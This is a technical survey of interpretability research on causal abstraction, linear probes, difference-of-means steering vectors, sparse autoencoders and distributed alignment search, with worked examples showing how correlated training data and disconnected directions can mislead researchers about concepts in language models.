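Researchers in causal inference have worked out general conditions under which a summary can itself serve as a cause. They call the summary a macro-variable and the detailed quantities it summarizes micro-variables. In *Multi-Level Cause-Effect Systems* (2015), Chalupka, Eberhardt and Perona give the example of a 30 Hz rhythm in the brain. The exact firing times of the neurons determine whether the rhythm is present, but many firing patterns produce it.

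Chalupka and colleagues define macro-variables by their effects. They place two micro-states in the same **causal class** if both have the same effect on the outcome, and the macro-variable records only the class, so its effect is well defined. In the two-activation example, all states with the same value of *3h₁ − h₂* form a class, so the macro-variable for this output is *3h₁ − h₂*, not the probe's *h₁ + h₂*. However, the classes depend on the outcome and may not correspond to any concept that people have a word for.

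Others start with a given summary and ask whether it is consistent with the detailed model. *Causal Consistency of Structural Equation Models* (2017), by Rubenstein, Weichwald and colleagues, proves that averages of micro-variables can form an exact higher-level model in some linear systems. If one set of variables affects another and a researcher averages both, each variable in the first set must have the same total effect on the second. Otherwise, the same rise in the first average could change the second by different amounts. This is proportional aggregation again, with equal weights.

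In *Abstracting Causal Models* (2018), Beckers and Halpern define a "constructive" abstraction as one that divides the micro-variables into separate groups, each of which determines one macro-variable. It may leave some micro-variables out. Grouping variables makes sense only if they "work the same way" under the interventions the model allows. Probes rarely fit this scheme as they stand. If a probe for gender and a probe for grammatical number both give weight to every activation in a layer, the researcher cannot assign each activation to just one of them.

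Limiting the allowed interventions can make the effect well defined. If the example allows only equal changes to *h₁* and *h₂*, then raising *z* by 1 always adds 1 to *y*.

### The actions that give a causal claim its meaning

Janzing and Garrido Mejia (2022) go further in *Phenomenological Causality*. They doubt that any consistency condition holds for most of the summary variables people talk about, and suggest that the available actions partly define what a causal claim means. For example, a city can reduce traffic on a road by imposing a strict speed limit or by improving public transport. The speed limit may push drivers onto other roads, while better public transport would not, so "the effect of less traffic" is undefined until someone specifies how the city reduces it.

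Even the direction of cause and effect can depend on which variables someone can change. In one of their examples, *X₁* determines *Y₁*, and *Y₂* determines *X₂*. Someone who can change only *X₁* and *Y₁* finds that raising *X₁* by 2 raises both the average of the *X* variables and the average of the *Y* variables by 1, while raising *Y₁* raises only the *Y* average. She concludes that the *X* average causes the *Y* average. Someone who can change only *X₂* and *Y₂* reaches the opposite conclusion, and both are correct given the variables they can change.

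Janzing and Garrido Mejia therefore begin with a set of elementary actions. By their definition, *X* causes *Y* if each action either changes *X* and preserves the relation between the two, or leaves *X* alone and changes the relation. They also consider the simpler option of making claims only about the actions, as if a machine's knobs were its only variables. They reject it because we would then give up on understanding what happens inside the machine. For a network, the simpler option would mean reporting that adding a certain vector to a certain layer raises a score by 2, without mentioning the concept.

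Their proposal suits economics better than it suits neural networks. A government has a limited number of policies, which narrows down what "raising GDP" could mean. A researcher with access to a network's activations can add any vector as easily as any other, so she has to decide for herself which changes count as changes to the concept, and state her choice when she reports the effect.

### Testing whether a high-level explanation is consistent

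Once she has decided, she can test for consistency directly. She picks a value of the high-level variable, chooses an activation vector that gives this value, runs the network with it and compares the output with what her high-level explanation predicts. She then repeats the test with other vectors that give the same value. In *Validating Causal Abstraction Metrics on Simulated Complex Systems*, Méloux, Pimentel and colleagues (2026) compared such tests with many other ways of scoring an explanation.

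They assembled ten simulated systems whose correct high-level explanations are known, including a gas, a population of predators and prey, a gene network and an old computer processor. Another is a transformer whose weights were generated by a compiler to carry out a known program. They also created flawed versions of each system, in which the explanation no longer fits, and checked whether more than thirty metrics gave low error to the correct explanations and higher error to the flawed ones. Metrics based on interventions did this best, while those based on matching outputs, sensitivity to inputs or information content, including probe accuracy, did not do it reliably.

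One of their smaller experiments involves a false mediator. The input *x* determines *m = 2x + 1* and, separately, *y = 3x + 2*. In the flawed explanation, *x* affects *y* through *m*, with *y = 1.5m + 0.5*. The explanation and the system agree for every input. When *x* is 1, *m* is 3 and both give *y = 5*. But if a researcher keeps *x* at 1 and sets *m* to 7, the explanation predicts 11 and the system still gives 5.

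There were six experiments of this type. The table shows which flaws three kinds of intervention metric detected. Interchange intervention accuracy, which is popular in research on neural networks, relies on activation patching and checks only the final output. The causal abstraction error, which Méloux and colleagues introduce, also checks intermediate variables. Its full version disturbs the parts of the system that the explanation leaves out, to confirm that they really are irrelevant. (They call this a test of "faithfulness", which has nothing to do with the statistical assumption of the same name.)

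| Flaw | Interchange intervention accuracy | Causal abstraction error, omitted parts left alone | Causal abstraction error, full version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden confounder | Missed | Missed | Detected |
| Hidden backup path to the output | Missed | Missed | Detected |
| Wrong intermediate variable | Missed | Detected | Detected |
| False mediator | Detected | Detected | Detected |
| Error in states that no input produces | Detected | Detected | Detected |
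| Wrong causal structure | Missed | Detected | Detected |

For most systems, about 30 interventions were enough for a stable score. Rare errors take more interventions to find. The compiled transformer ranks the tokens in a sequence, and the flawed explanation of it fails only when the first token is the smallest. The number of interventions needed there grew in proportion to the sequence's length.

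These results support testing concepts by intervention, but the benchmark is easier than the problem a researcher faces with a probe. Méloux and colleagues wrote the map from low-level to high-level variables by hand for each system, and assigned each low-level variable to at most one high-level variable. In the gas and predator–prey systems, the simulator calculates the totals and the map only copies them, so these systems provide little evidence about what happens when one reading corresponds to many states. Only two of the ten systems have any omitted variables to disturb, so most of the evidence about disturbing them comes from the smaller experiments.

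The causal abstraction error also needs a rule for choosing among the states that share a reading. Suppose a researcher's explanation of the two-activation network is *y = z*, and she starts with both activations at zero. If she sets *z* to 1 by raising *h₁* alone, the explanation is wrong by 2, and if she raises *h₂* alone, it is wrong by 2 in the other direction. If she always moves the two equally, she will measure an error of zero and accept the explanation. Sampling widely from the compatible states prevents this, but she could still adjust the map until the explanation passes. Méloux and colleagues acknowledge that a complicated enough map could pass without being a good explanation.

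## How correlated training data enter a probe or steering direction

A researcher can avoid choosing between many ways of setting a concept by always adding the same vector to the activations, but she usually has to learn the vector from labelled examples. If the examples that have the concept also tend to share some other property, adding the vector will change both.

*The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Text Embedding Interpolation for Continuous Image Steering* (2026) gives an example from image generation. A researcher can make an "age" direction by comparing prompts about young people with prompts about old people. If the young people in the prompts are women and the old people are men, steering along that direction changes the person's gender as well as their age.

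### The difference of two averages

The usual recipe for a steering direction is the **difference of means**. The researcher averages the activations of examples that have the concept and subtracts the average of those that do not. Suppose that each activation vector comes about as follows:

*h = C·u + D·v + noise*

*C* is the concept, which is +1 when present and −1 when absent, and *D* is another property with the same two values. The vectors *u* and *v* have length 1 and are at right angles, so the network represents the two properties without overlap. Each property is present in half of the training examples, and ρ is the correlation between *C* and *D* in those examples. (In the sensitivity analysis, ρ was the correlation between error terms.) If ρ is 0.6, *C* and *D* match in 80% of the examples.

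1. Among examples with *C = +1*, *D* is +1 in 80% of cases and −1 in 20%, so its average is 0.6. In general, the average is ρ.
2. The noise averages out, so the mean activation of these examples is *u + ρv*.
3. By the same reasoning, the mean activation of examples with *C = −1* is *−u − ρv*.
4. Half the difference between the two means is *u + ρv*.

Suppose that the output responds to *v* with strength 1 and to *u* not at all, so the concept has no effect on the output. Adding the learned direction still raises the output by 0.6. More training examples would not help, because the 0.6 comes from the correlation and not from sampling error.

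A regression of the output on *C* that leaves out *D* would give the same number. By the omitted-variable formula, its coefficient is the effect of *C* plus the effect of *D* times the slope of *D* on *C*, which here is 0 + 1 × 0.6. More generally, if the output responds to *u* with strength *a* and to *v* with strength *b*, the regression coefficient and the steering effect are both *a + bρ*. Steering therefore brings back the bias that unmeasured confounders cause in studies of people, even though the researcher sets the activations herself. The difference is that 0.6 is the true effect of adding this particular vector, and her mistake is to call it the effect of *C*.

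Random labelling mistakes do less harm. If 10% of the labels are wrong at random, half the difference of means shrinks to *0.8(u + ρv)*, which points in the same direction. *Understanding and Mitigating Dataset Corruption in LLM Steering* (2026) reports that, in language models, randomly mislabelled examples did not systematically turn the direction, but examples of a different behaviour turned it towards that behaviour. Robust averaging, which limits the influence of outlying examples, only partly corrected this shift.

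### What a probe does instead

A linear discriminant probe looks for the weighted sum of activations that best separates the two groups relative to the spread within them. In this example, that means dividing each part of the difference of means by the variance in its direction. If the noise has variance *s* in every direction, the variance within each group is *s* along *u*. Along *v* it is *s + 1 − ρ²*, because *D* still varies among examples with the same *C*. The weights are therefore 1/*s* on *u* and *ρ/(s + 1 − ρ²)* on *v*. Scaled so that the *u*-part is 1, the *v*-part is:

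*ρs / (s + 1 − ρ²)*

| Size of the *v*-part | ρ = 0.6 | ρ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| Probe, *s* = 0.1 | 0.08 | 0.31 |
| Probe, *s* = 1 | 0.37 | 0.76 |
| Probe, *s* = 10 | 0.56 | 0.88 |
| Difference of means | 0.60 | 0.90 |

The probe contains some of *D*, though less than the difference of means does. When the activations are noisy, knowing *D* helps predict *C*, so an accurate probe should use it. This is a problem only when the researcher treats the probe's weights as the concept. With *s* = 1 and ρ = 0.6, steering with these weights would raise the output by 0.37, although *C* has no effect on the output.

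A probe can also give weight to an activation that is unrelated to *C*. Suppose that one activation is *C + N* and another is *N*, where *N* is noise that they share. The best probe subtracts the second from the first, which leaves exactly *C*. But steering with these weights also lowers the second activation, and this may affect the output. Steering with the difference of means does not change the second activation, because its average is the same in both groups.

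This may partly explain why probes tend to make weaker steering directions. In *Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment*, Shafran and Geva (2026) measured how strongly small movements along a direction change a model's output, using 50 concepts and four language models. Directions from the difference of means had 26.4% more influence than those from linear probes.

### Earlier warnings about probes

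Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022), in *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection*, proved that a probe for a concept may use other features even when the concept's own features are enough for perfect accuracy. Their proof concerns max-margin probes, which place the boundary between two groups as far as possible from the nearest examples. Logistic regression approaches the same boundary if trained long enough on groups that a straight boundary can separate.

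Four made-up examples show how this happens:

| Example | *C* | Position along *u* | Position along *v* |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | +1 | 3 | −1 |
| 3 | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| 4 | −1 | −3 | 1 |

A probe that uses only *u* separates the groups and keeps a distance of 1 from the nearest examples. Giving *u* and *v* equal weight increases that distance to about 1.41, so the max-margin method produces that probe instead. The distance increases because *v* agrees with *C* in the two hardest cases, examples 1 and 3. Across all four examples *v* and *C* are uncorrelated, so *v* contaminates the probe but contributes nothing to the difference of means.

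Kumar and colleagues mainly studied attempts to remove a concept from a network, for example to stop a classifier from using gender. One popular method trains a probe for the concept and deletes each activation's component along the probe's weights. Some researchers then take a drop in the network's accuracy as evidence that it had been using the concept. In the example above, this deletion maps examples 1 and 3 both to zero, which erases the difference in *v* between them. A network that used only *v* would do worse, and a researcher would wrongly conclude that it had used *C*. In experiments on three text datasets and a synthetic one, Kumar and colleagues found that the deletion removed more of the features needed for the main task as the correlation grew, until the classifier was guessing at random.

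Canby, Davies and colleagues (2024), in *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?*, proposed a way to measure such damage. They worked with BERT, an older language model, on sentences such as "the boy with the keys [MASK] the door", where the verb should agree with "boy" and not with "keys". An intervention that changes the subject from singular to plural should meet two requirements:

- **Completeness.** A separate probe for the subject's number should now read "plural". If it gives "plural" a probability of 90%, completeness is 0.9.
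- **Selectivity.** A separate probe for the other noun's number should give the same reading as before. If its probability of "plural" falls from 80% to 50%, selectivity is 1 − 0.3/0.8, or about 0.63. (The 0.8 is the largest change possible from that starting point.)

The overall score, reliability, is the harmonic mean of completeness and selectivity, about 0.74 in this case. An intervention that does nothing is perfectly selective but has a reliability of zero if its completeness is zero.

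No method Canby and colleagues tested was reliable in every layer. Methods that delete a concept were much less reliable than methods that change its value, so part of the earlier criticism applies mainly to deletion. *Inference Time Causal Probing in LLMs* (2026) has since applied the same measures to Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Pythia-70M. The separate probes would also confuse the two nouns if their grammatical numbers were correlated in the training data, so Canby and colleagues trained these probes on a subset of sentences in which the numbers were independent. They could do this because they knew which other property to control for, and selectivity measures damage only to properties that researchers choose to test.

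### A planted correlation with topic

In *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering*, Xenos, Plitsis and colleagues (2026) deliberately introduced a correlation into the training data to test its effect. They took ten concepts from the steering benchmark AxBench and sorted the examples into five topics. They then built two training sets of the same size, one with the natural mix of topics and one with about 90% of its examples from a single topic.

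Their basic direction, a variant of the difference of means, was the average for one concept minus the average over all the concepts. They compared it with an "oracle" that used the true topic labels to remove the topic component from the direction, and with their own method, which does not use topic labels. The benchmark's score, from 0 to 2, combines ratings of how well the steered text expresses the concept, follows the instruction and reads as fluent English.

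| Training set | Direction | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Natural mix | Basic | 0.565 |
| Skewed | Basic | 0.306 |
| Skewed | Basic, with the topic component deleted | 0.583 |
| Skewed | Their own method | 0.543 |

The skew in the training data cut the basic direction's score by 46%. Removing the topic component more than reversed the drop, which is good evidence that this component caused it. The two training sets were the same size, so a shortage of data cannot explain the drop.

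The cosine similarity between the skewed direction and the topic direction was 0.849 (1 means identical directions and 0 means perpendicular ones). The topic component was therefore about 1.6 times as long as the rest of the skewed direction. The formula *u + ρv* assumes that both properties move the activations equally far, so the unwanted part can never be longer than the wanted part. Topic evidently moved the activations further than these concepts did. If that is common, topic could dominate a steering direction even when its correlation with the concept is modest. But a 90% skew is extreme, and ten concepts are too few to show how large the problem is in ordinary training data.

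### A repair that only changed the answer

*Evaluating the Semantic Specificity of Representation Steering in Language Models* (Yuan and Vlachos, 2026) examines a case in which the correlation was almost perfect. The small language model Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct had to label pairs of statements as "entailment" (one follows from the other) or "contradiction" (they conflict). It answered "entailment" every time, so it got all 4,957 contradictions wrong.

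To correct this, they computed a steering vector from the difference between the model's average activations on the items it got right and on those it got wrong. But the model got nearly every entailment item right and every contradiction item wrong, so the two groups nearly matched the two classes. These data therefore could not be used to distinguish better reasoning from a general preference for one of the two answers.

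When steered only on contradictions, the model got all of them right. On 500 entailment items, its accuracy was 99.6% without steering and 40.4% with it, with 298 false "contradiction" answers. If steering had improved the model's reasoning, its correct answers should have stayed the same. A vector from principal component analysis, another common method, reduced accuracy to 44.2%.

The timing of the effect is stronger evidence that the vector changed only the answer. The model wrote out its reasoning before giving a label. Steering it only at the label had the full effect on contradictions, while steering only during the reasoning had none. Adding a constant to the label's score also matched the vector's accuracy on three other reasoning tests.

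Other parts of the paper are less clear. Yuan and Vlachos define the vector as pointing from contradiction to entailment, so adding it should produce more "entailment" answers, not fewer. They also state that no steering strength corrects the contradictions without harming the entailment items. But they report perfect accuracy on the original benchmark at strengths from 0.25 to 1, and 68% at 1.5, the strength they chose. If those figures are right, part of the collapse may come from steering too strongly.

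### Directions that detect a concept but suppress it

Correlated data can reverse the effect of steering. Suppose the output responds to *u* with strength 0.3 and to *v* with strength −1. If ρ is 0.6, steering with *u + ρv* changes the output by 0.3 − 0.6 = −0.3. The direction would still detect the concept well, but adding it would suppress the behaviour that the concept promotes.

Torop, Masoomi and Dy (2026), in *Inverted Detection and Control in Steering Vectors*, found directions that behave in this way. They tested three language models and five concepts, including truthfulness, refusal and wealth-seeking, and computed a difference of means for each attention head. For each of the 15 model–concept pairs, they picked three directions that detected the concept well but steered the model away from it when added. One direction for wealth-seeking in Qwen 2.5 14B gave a random wealth-seeking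 example a higher reading than a random other example 97% of the time, but adding more of it made the model choose the wealth-seeking answer less often.

Because Torop and colleagues searched for the strongest cases, the 45 directions do not show how common the problem is. A second experiment suggests it matters in practice. They used each direction's effect on later attention heads to predict which directions were inverted, then reversed those directions in an existing method that steers many heads together. This improved the results in 27 of 30 tests, by between 0.9% and 138%.

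They do not show that correlated training data are the cause, and other causes are possible. Shafran and Geva found that the best direction for promoting a concept varies widely between prompts. Adding a direction that matched the prompt poorly could suppress the concept. So even a direction that reflects *C* perfectly could have the wrong effect.

A network can also represent a concept in a form that steering does not affect. Billa (2026), in *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed*, applied a model's final output step to its earlier layers to test whether they already gave the right answer. For questions about which country a capital city belongs to, they did so at best 28% of the time in Gemma-2-2B, while a small trained network extracted the answer every time. Across 24 concepts, higher scores on this test went with stronger steering effects (rank correlations of 0.86 to 0.91 in five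 models). These concepts all had two possible answers, similar numbers of examples for each and consistent wording. Across concepts without such controls, the correlation was 0.18 and not statistically significant.

### Restricting a probe to influential directions

One response is to train probes only on directions that affect the output. For each concept, Shafran and Geva found the 128 directions in which small changes to the activations most influenced the output, and restricted the probe to them. Steering improved by a median of 17% for Llama, 23% for Mistral, 57% for Qwen and 118% for Gemma. Accuracy at detecting the concept fell only from 93.8% to 90.4%.

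These "causal probes" often performed about as well as the difference of means, so much of the gain may come from removing weights that only cancel noise. The method removes correlated properties that don't affect the output, but it keeps confounders that do. In the first example, the output depends on *v* but not on *u*. Restricting the probe to directions that affect the output would delete *u* and keep *v*, leaving a probe for *D* that the researcher believes is a probe for *C*. At ρ = 0.6, its readings would match *C* at most 80% of the time, so a large drop in detection accuracy would be a warning sign.

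### Balanced data

The obvious remedy is to make *C* and *D* independent in the training data. At ρ = 0.6, examples in which the two match outnumber those in which they differ four to one, so discarding matching examples until the numbers are equal leaves 40% of the data. The same procedure leaves 10% at ρ = 0.9 and none at ρ = 1.

Yuan and Vlachos suggest balancing the right and wrong answers within each class. But their model never got a contradiction right, so one of the four groups they need is empty and overlap fails. They would first need prompts or another model that produced some correct answers on contradictions.

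The researcher also has to know what *D* is before she can balance it. Xenos and colleagues warn that a dataset balanced for known confounders can still have hidden imbalances. Even balanced data may not be enough for some probes. In the four examples above, *v* and *C* were uncorrelated, but the max-margin probe still used *v*.

### Minimal pairs

A **minimal pair** is two inputs that are identical except for the concept, such as "a shot of a young woman" and "a shot of an old woman". Gender is the same in both, so it cancels out of the difference. Any other property that is the same within each pair also cancels, even if nobody has listed it.

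Minimal pairs don't control for anything that changes along with the concept. If a researcher writes pairs of polite and rude replies and the polite ones are always longer, length will be part of her politeness direction. Many concepts also have no obvious minimal pair. Kumar and colleagues discuss classifiers that judge the sentiment of tweets and may be influenced by the author's gender. Nobody knows exactly which words would have been different if someone of another gender had written the tweet.

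### Projecting out a known confounder

The oracle in the topic experiment removed the steering direction's component along the topic direction. This works if the researcher has an accurate direction for the confounder. If she learns that direction from the same correlated data, it will be contaminated too.

In the first example, the difference of means for *D* gives *v + ρu* instead of *v*. If the researcher deletes this component from her direction for *C*, *u + ρv*, the remainder is orthogonal to *v + ρu*, so it is a multiple of *u − ρv*. The unwanted *v* part is as large as before, relative to *u*, but has the opposite sign. At ρ = 0.6, a false effect of +0.6 per unit of *u* becomes −0.6.

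She can avoid this by regressing the activations on *C* and *D* together. The coefficients are then the directions *u* and *v*, because each one describes how the activations change with one property while the other stays fixed. She needs a label for *D* on every example, and at least some examples in which *C* and *D* differ.

Xenos and colleagues propose a method that needs no labels for the confounder. It compares the target concept with a set of other concepts and keeps only the directions in which the target's examples vary more than the others do. In the topic experiment, this reduced the cosine similarity with the topic direction from 0.849 to 0.071. Five to ten other concepts were enough for most of the benefit. The method works for topic because topic also varies among the examples of other concepts. If a property varies only among the target's examples, the method cannot separate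 it from the concept and will keep it in the steering direction.

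## Sparse autoencoder features and directions found by optimisation

A direction found by comparing labelled groups can also pick up any property that correlates with the label. Two common methods avoid this comparison. Sparse autoencoders break activations down into recurring parts, which researchers name afterwards, but the parts still depend on which concepts occur together in the data. Researchers can also use optimisation to search for a direction that changes the output in the intended way when patched, but this can produce a direction that the network does not normally use.

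### Setting one feature

A **sparse autoencoder** is a small network that rebuilds another network's activations from a long list of learned directions, using only a few of them at a time. Leaving out a constant, it writes an activation vector as:

*h = f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + error*

Each *d* is a direction of length 1, and each *f* is its feature's strength, which is zero for most features on any one input. The error is the original vector minus the rebuilt one. There are usually more features than activations.

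Training a sparse autoencoder uses no concept labels. Afterwards a person or, often, another language model names each feature from the texts on which it is strongly active. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, point out that such a description predicts when a feature is active but does not confirm what the feature does. Descriptions can score well even when they describe random structure.

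To raise feature 1 by 2, a researcher adds *2d₁* to the activation vector. All the other strengths and the error stay as they were, so this instruction does not have the ambiguity of setting a probe's reading. (If she passed on the rebuilt vector instead, she would also delete the error, and that could change the output too.)

However, the other features stay fixed only in this equation, because the later layers receive *h* rather than the list of strengths. Suppose that *d₁* and *d₂* have a cosine of 0.5, and that a later layer reads feature 2 as the projection *d₂ · h*. Adding *2d₁* raises that projection by 2 × 0.5 = 1, so part of the measured effect of feature 1 may come from the second concept.

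The change may not appear in the autoencoder's feature strengths, because many autoencoders set a feature's strength to zero unless its reading passes a threshold. If the threshold is 1.5 and both readings start at zero, raising feature 1 by 2 leaves feature 2's strength at zero, but raising feature 1 by 4 makes feature 2's strength positive.

### Merged and split features

Suppose two concepts have directions *u* and *v* at right angles, and always occur together at strength 1. An autoencoder can rebuild *u + v* from two features, or from one feature that points halfway between *u* and *v*. Using one feature is sparser, so training tends to produce the merged feature. Adding this feature to the activations moves both concepts at once, as does adding a direction learned from perfectly correlated labels.

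Now suppose that the concepts occur together in 80% of inputs and each occurs alone in 10%.

| Features available | Average number in use | Average total strength |
|---|---|---|
| *u* and *v* | 1.8 | 1.8 |
| *u*, *v* and the merged feature | 1 | 1.33 |

The second list is sparser by either measure, but it splits the first concept between two features. The *u* feature is active only when the first concept occurs without the second. A researcher who set it to zero to test whether the network uses the first concept would change nothing in eight out of nine inputs that contain the concept.

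### Learning from differences between texts

*Sparse Shift Autoencoders for Identifying Concepts from Large Language Model Activations* (Joshi, Dittadi and colleagues, 2025) applies the same technique to differences between activations. The method subtracts the activation vector of one text from that of another, using pairs such as "pretty pink round matte frame" and "ugly grey round metallic frame". The autoencoder then rebuilds the difference from as few changes as possible. Researchers don't have to specify which concepts changed, and whatever stays the same cancels out, as it does with minimal pairs.

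They prove that this method recovers the direction of every concept that varies within pairs, up to its length and its place in the list. The proof assumes an autoencoder with one feature per varying concept, the right limit on sparsity and unlimited data. It also needs these conditions:

- Activations are a weighted sum of concept directions.
- No varying concept's direction is a combination of the others, and the observed changes do not leave out any part of the space that these directions span.
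- For any two varying concepts, some pairs change the first and not the second, and some change the second and not the first.
- The sizes of the changes vary continuously, so that concepts that change together do not always do so in the same proportion.

The pairs do not have to isolate a single concept. For example, with age, gender and mood, pairs that each change two of the three are enough, as long as every combination of two occurs.

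The last two conditions prevent merging. Suppose that both concepts change in 80% of pairs and each changes alone in 10%, by varying amounts. With the true directions, *u* and *v*, a pair needs 1.8 features on average. If the merged direction replaces *v*, joint changes still need two features, because the two amounts rarely match. A change in *v* alone now needs two as well, so the average rises to 1.9. The proof shows that any mixing of the true directions raises the average.

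Joshi and colleagues tested their method on the language model Gemma-2-2B and scored how well the learned features matched known concepts, where 1 is a perfect match. On a dataset with two correlated concepts, their method scored 0.90. GemmaScope, a public collection of ordinary sparse autoencoders, scored 0.58, and linear probes with access to the labels scored 0.77. But each pair in that dataset changed at most one concept, which is the easiest case for the method. On a dataset in which two concepts could change at once, the method scored 0.89 and GemmaScope 0.84. On an existing dataset about refusal, the method scored 0.62, GemmaScope 0.61 and the linear probes 0.90.

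Joshi and colleagues suggest that researchers can make pairs by sampling any two texts, but random sampling does not guarantee the third condition. If sentiment and topic always change together, as in an example from Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, the method cannot separate them.

### More concepts than dimensions

A language model may represent far more concepts than a layer has activations, which researchers call **superposition**. Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Cylindrical Representation Hypothesis for Language Model Steering*, argue that some spillover between concepts is then unavoidable. A space of *d* dimensions can hold at most *d* directions at right angles to each other. In a plane, three directions come closest to being at right angles when they lie at 0, 60 and 120 degrees. Moving the activations by 2 along one direction then changes the reading along each of the others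 by 1, up or down.

In this arrangement, the second direction is also the exact sum of the first and third. One unit of the second concept therefore produces the same vector as one unit each of the first and third, and no experiment on the activations could distinguish the two cases. Gao and colleagues prove that different combinations of concepts can produce the same vector whenever there are more concepts than dimensions.

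The overlap caused by having more directions than dimensions can be small. For 7,680 directions in 768 dimensions, a standard bound puts the root-mean-square cosine between them at no less than 0.034. At that minimum, raising one feature by 2 typically shifts another's reading by about 0.07. Related concepts may overlap much more, but that does not follow from the number of dimensions alone.

Gao and colleagues explain why a steering vector works on some prompts and not on others by how much it overlaps with the change in activations between each prompt and a version that asks for the concept. When they removed the part of the steering vector at right angles to this change, the output stayed coherent at higher steering strengths, but the concept also took more steering to appear. In Gemma-2B-IT, prompts that needed similar changes did not respond at similar strengths (correlation −0.034).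 Their theory predicts this, but noise in measuring the strength at which the concept first appears would produce the same result.

### Directions chosen for their effect

**Distributed alignment search**, or DAS, starts with a hypothesis about a variable that the network uses. The researcher collects pairs of prompts, A and B, and picks a direction *v* of length 1. She patches only the part of the activation along that direction:

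*h_A + (v · h_B − v · h_A) v*

She then adjusts *v* by gradient descent until the output for A changes as it should if the variable took its value from B. A direction that only correlates with the variable would fail because patching it would not change the output.

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, show that a direction can pass this test without carrying the variable in ordinary runs. They construct a network that copies its input, *x*, through three hidden activations:

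*h = (x, 0, x)*

*y = 0·h₁ + 2·h₂ + 1·h₃ = x*

The first activation is **disconnected**. It varies with the input but doesn't affect the output. The second is **dormant**. It is zero for every input but would affect the output if it changed. The third carries the signal. The table shows the results of running the network on *x = 1* and patching in values from *x = 5*.

| Patched direction | Hidden activations | Output |
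|---|---|---|
| None | (1, 0, 1) | 1 |
| *h₁* | (5, 0, 1) | 1 |
| *h₂* | (1, 0, 1) | 1 |
| *h₃* | (1, 0, 5) | 5 |
| Equal mix of *h₁* and *h₂* | (3, 2, 1) | 5 |

Patching the mixed direction has the same effect as patching *h₃*. The two inputs differ along this direction only because their *h₁* values differ, but the patch moves both *h₁* and *h₂*, so the difference in *h₁* also changes *h₂*.

Real networks have many disconnected directions. An MLP in the smallest GPT-2 has 3,072 hidden activations, which the network compresses into 768 numbers before passing them on. Changes along at least 2,304 dimensions therefore have no effect.

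### The numbers in GPT-2

Makelov and colleagues looked for such a direction in the smallest GPT-2, using sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a book to". The model normally answers "Mary", and earlier research had found that it uses the order of the names to choose this answer. That research had also found that the MLP in layer 8 contributes little. Makelov and colleagues used DAS to find one direction for name order in this MLP and another in the residual stream after layer 8.

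The table shows how much each patch reduced the model's preference for the right name. A value of 0% means no change, and a value above 100% means the model prefers the wrong name on average. The "disconnected" part of the residual stream is the part that three important later attention heads do not read.

| What they patched | MLP | Residual stream |
|---|---|---|
| Direction found by DAS | 46.7% | 140.7% |
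| The same without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 127.5% |
| Disconnected part alone | 0% | 13.9% |
| All activations at that location | −8% | 123.6% |

Removing the disconnected part of each direction eliminates most of the MLP direction's effect but almost none of the residual-stream direction's. Makelov and colleagues found the same pattern in a larger GPT-2 model when they searched for MLP directions that would change a fact the model recalls, such as which city the Eiffel Tower is in.

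Makelov and colleagues also consider describing the small network in terms of *a = (h₁ + h₂)/√2* and *b = (h₁ − h₂)/√2*, which makes the output *√2(a − b) + h₃*. Because *a* and *b* are equal on every ordinary input, they look like two active pathways that cancel, and patching *a* alone stops them from cancelling. Both descriptions are mathematically correct, but Makelov and colleagues find the cancelling version less plausible for GPT-2. When they replaced the MLP's weights with random numbers, they still found a direction with an even stronger effect, so the effect does not depend on anything the MLP learned.

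### The dispute over the word "illusion"

Makelov and colleagues call this an interpretability illusion. Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) reject the term in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*. They apply the test to *h₃*, which plainly carries the signal in the small network, by removing its disconnected part. In that network, only movement along (0, 2, 1) affects the output. The part of *h₃* along that line is (0, 0.4, 0.2), and patching with it raises the output from 1 to 1.8 instead of 5. The direction loses 80% of its effect, so by this test it would be an illusion too.

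This counterexample depends on whether the remaining part is rescaled to length 1 before patching, as Wu and colleagues note the original code does. With rescaling, the patch adds (0, 1.6, 0.8) and the output is 5, so *h₃* loses nothing, although Wu and colleagues write that rescaling would make the loss larger. The mixed direction also loses nothing, because its remaining part lies along the same line. Without rescaling, the mixed direction keeps 40% of its effect and *h₃* only 20%. The small network is therefore too simple for this test to tell a good direction from a bad one.

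Their more general objection, which does not depend on the example, is that inputs move activations in many directions that have no effect on later layers, so a real representation may well have a large disconnected part.

Wu and colleagues also consider the GPT-2 evidence weak. Patching the MLP direction made the model choose the wrong name in only 4.2% of cases, whereas their own work with DAS on another model had reached about 85%. They conclude that the search failed to find anything. Makelov and colleagues argue that several components often share a signal, so a component matters if patching it removes half of the model's preference, even if that alone rarely changes the answer.

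The −8% is the most informative figure for a question about mediation, because changing the name order changes many activations in the MLP, and together these changes do not move the model towards the other name. The 46.7% correctly measures the effect of a patch that changes one coordinate and holds the others fixed, but it is not evidence that name order affects the answer through this MLP in ordinary runs. Makelov and colleagues recommend searching in the residual stream instead, and using other checks, such as finding which components write to the direction.

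DAS at least restricts the researcher to straight directions. If she could use any reversible function to translate activations into the variables of her explanation and back, almost any explanation would pass a patching test, given two conditions. First, every prompt must give a different activation vector, so that the function can identify the prompt and work out any variable from it, even one the network doesn't compute. Second, the network must have enough activation vectors for each answer, because the function "sets" a variable by returning a vector that leads to the answer her explanation predicts. The explanation's success would then be due to the function rather than the network.

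### Many steering vectors with the same effect

Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026), in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, ask whether a steering vector's effect on the output is enough to determine the vector. Their argument has three steps:

1. For small changes, adding *αv* to a layer changes the output scores by about *αJv*, where *J* is a matrix that gives the sensitivity of each score to each activation.
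2. If some direction *n* has no effect, so that *Jn = 0*, then *J(v + n) = Jv*.
3. The vectors *v*, *v + n*, *v + 2n* and so on all have the same effect, so nobody can tell from the output which of them represents the concept.

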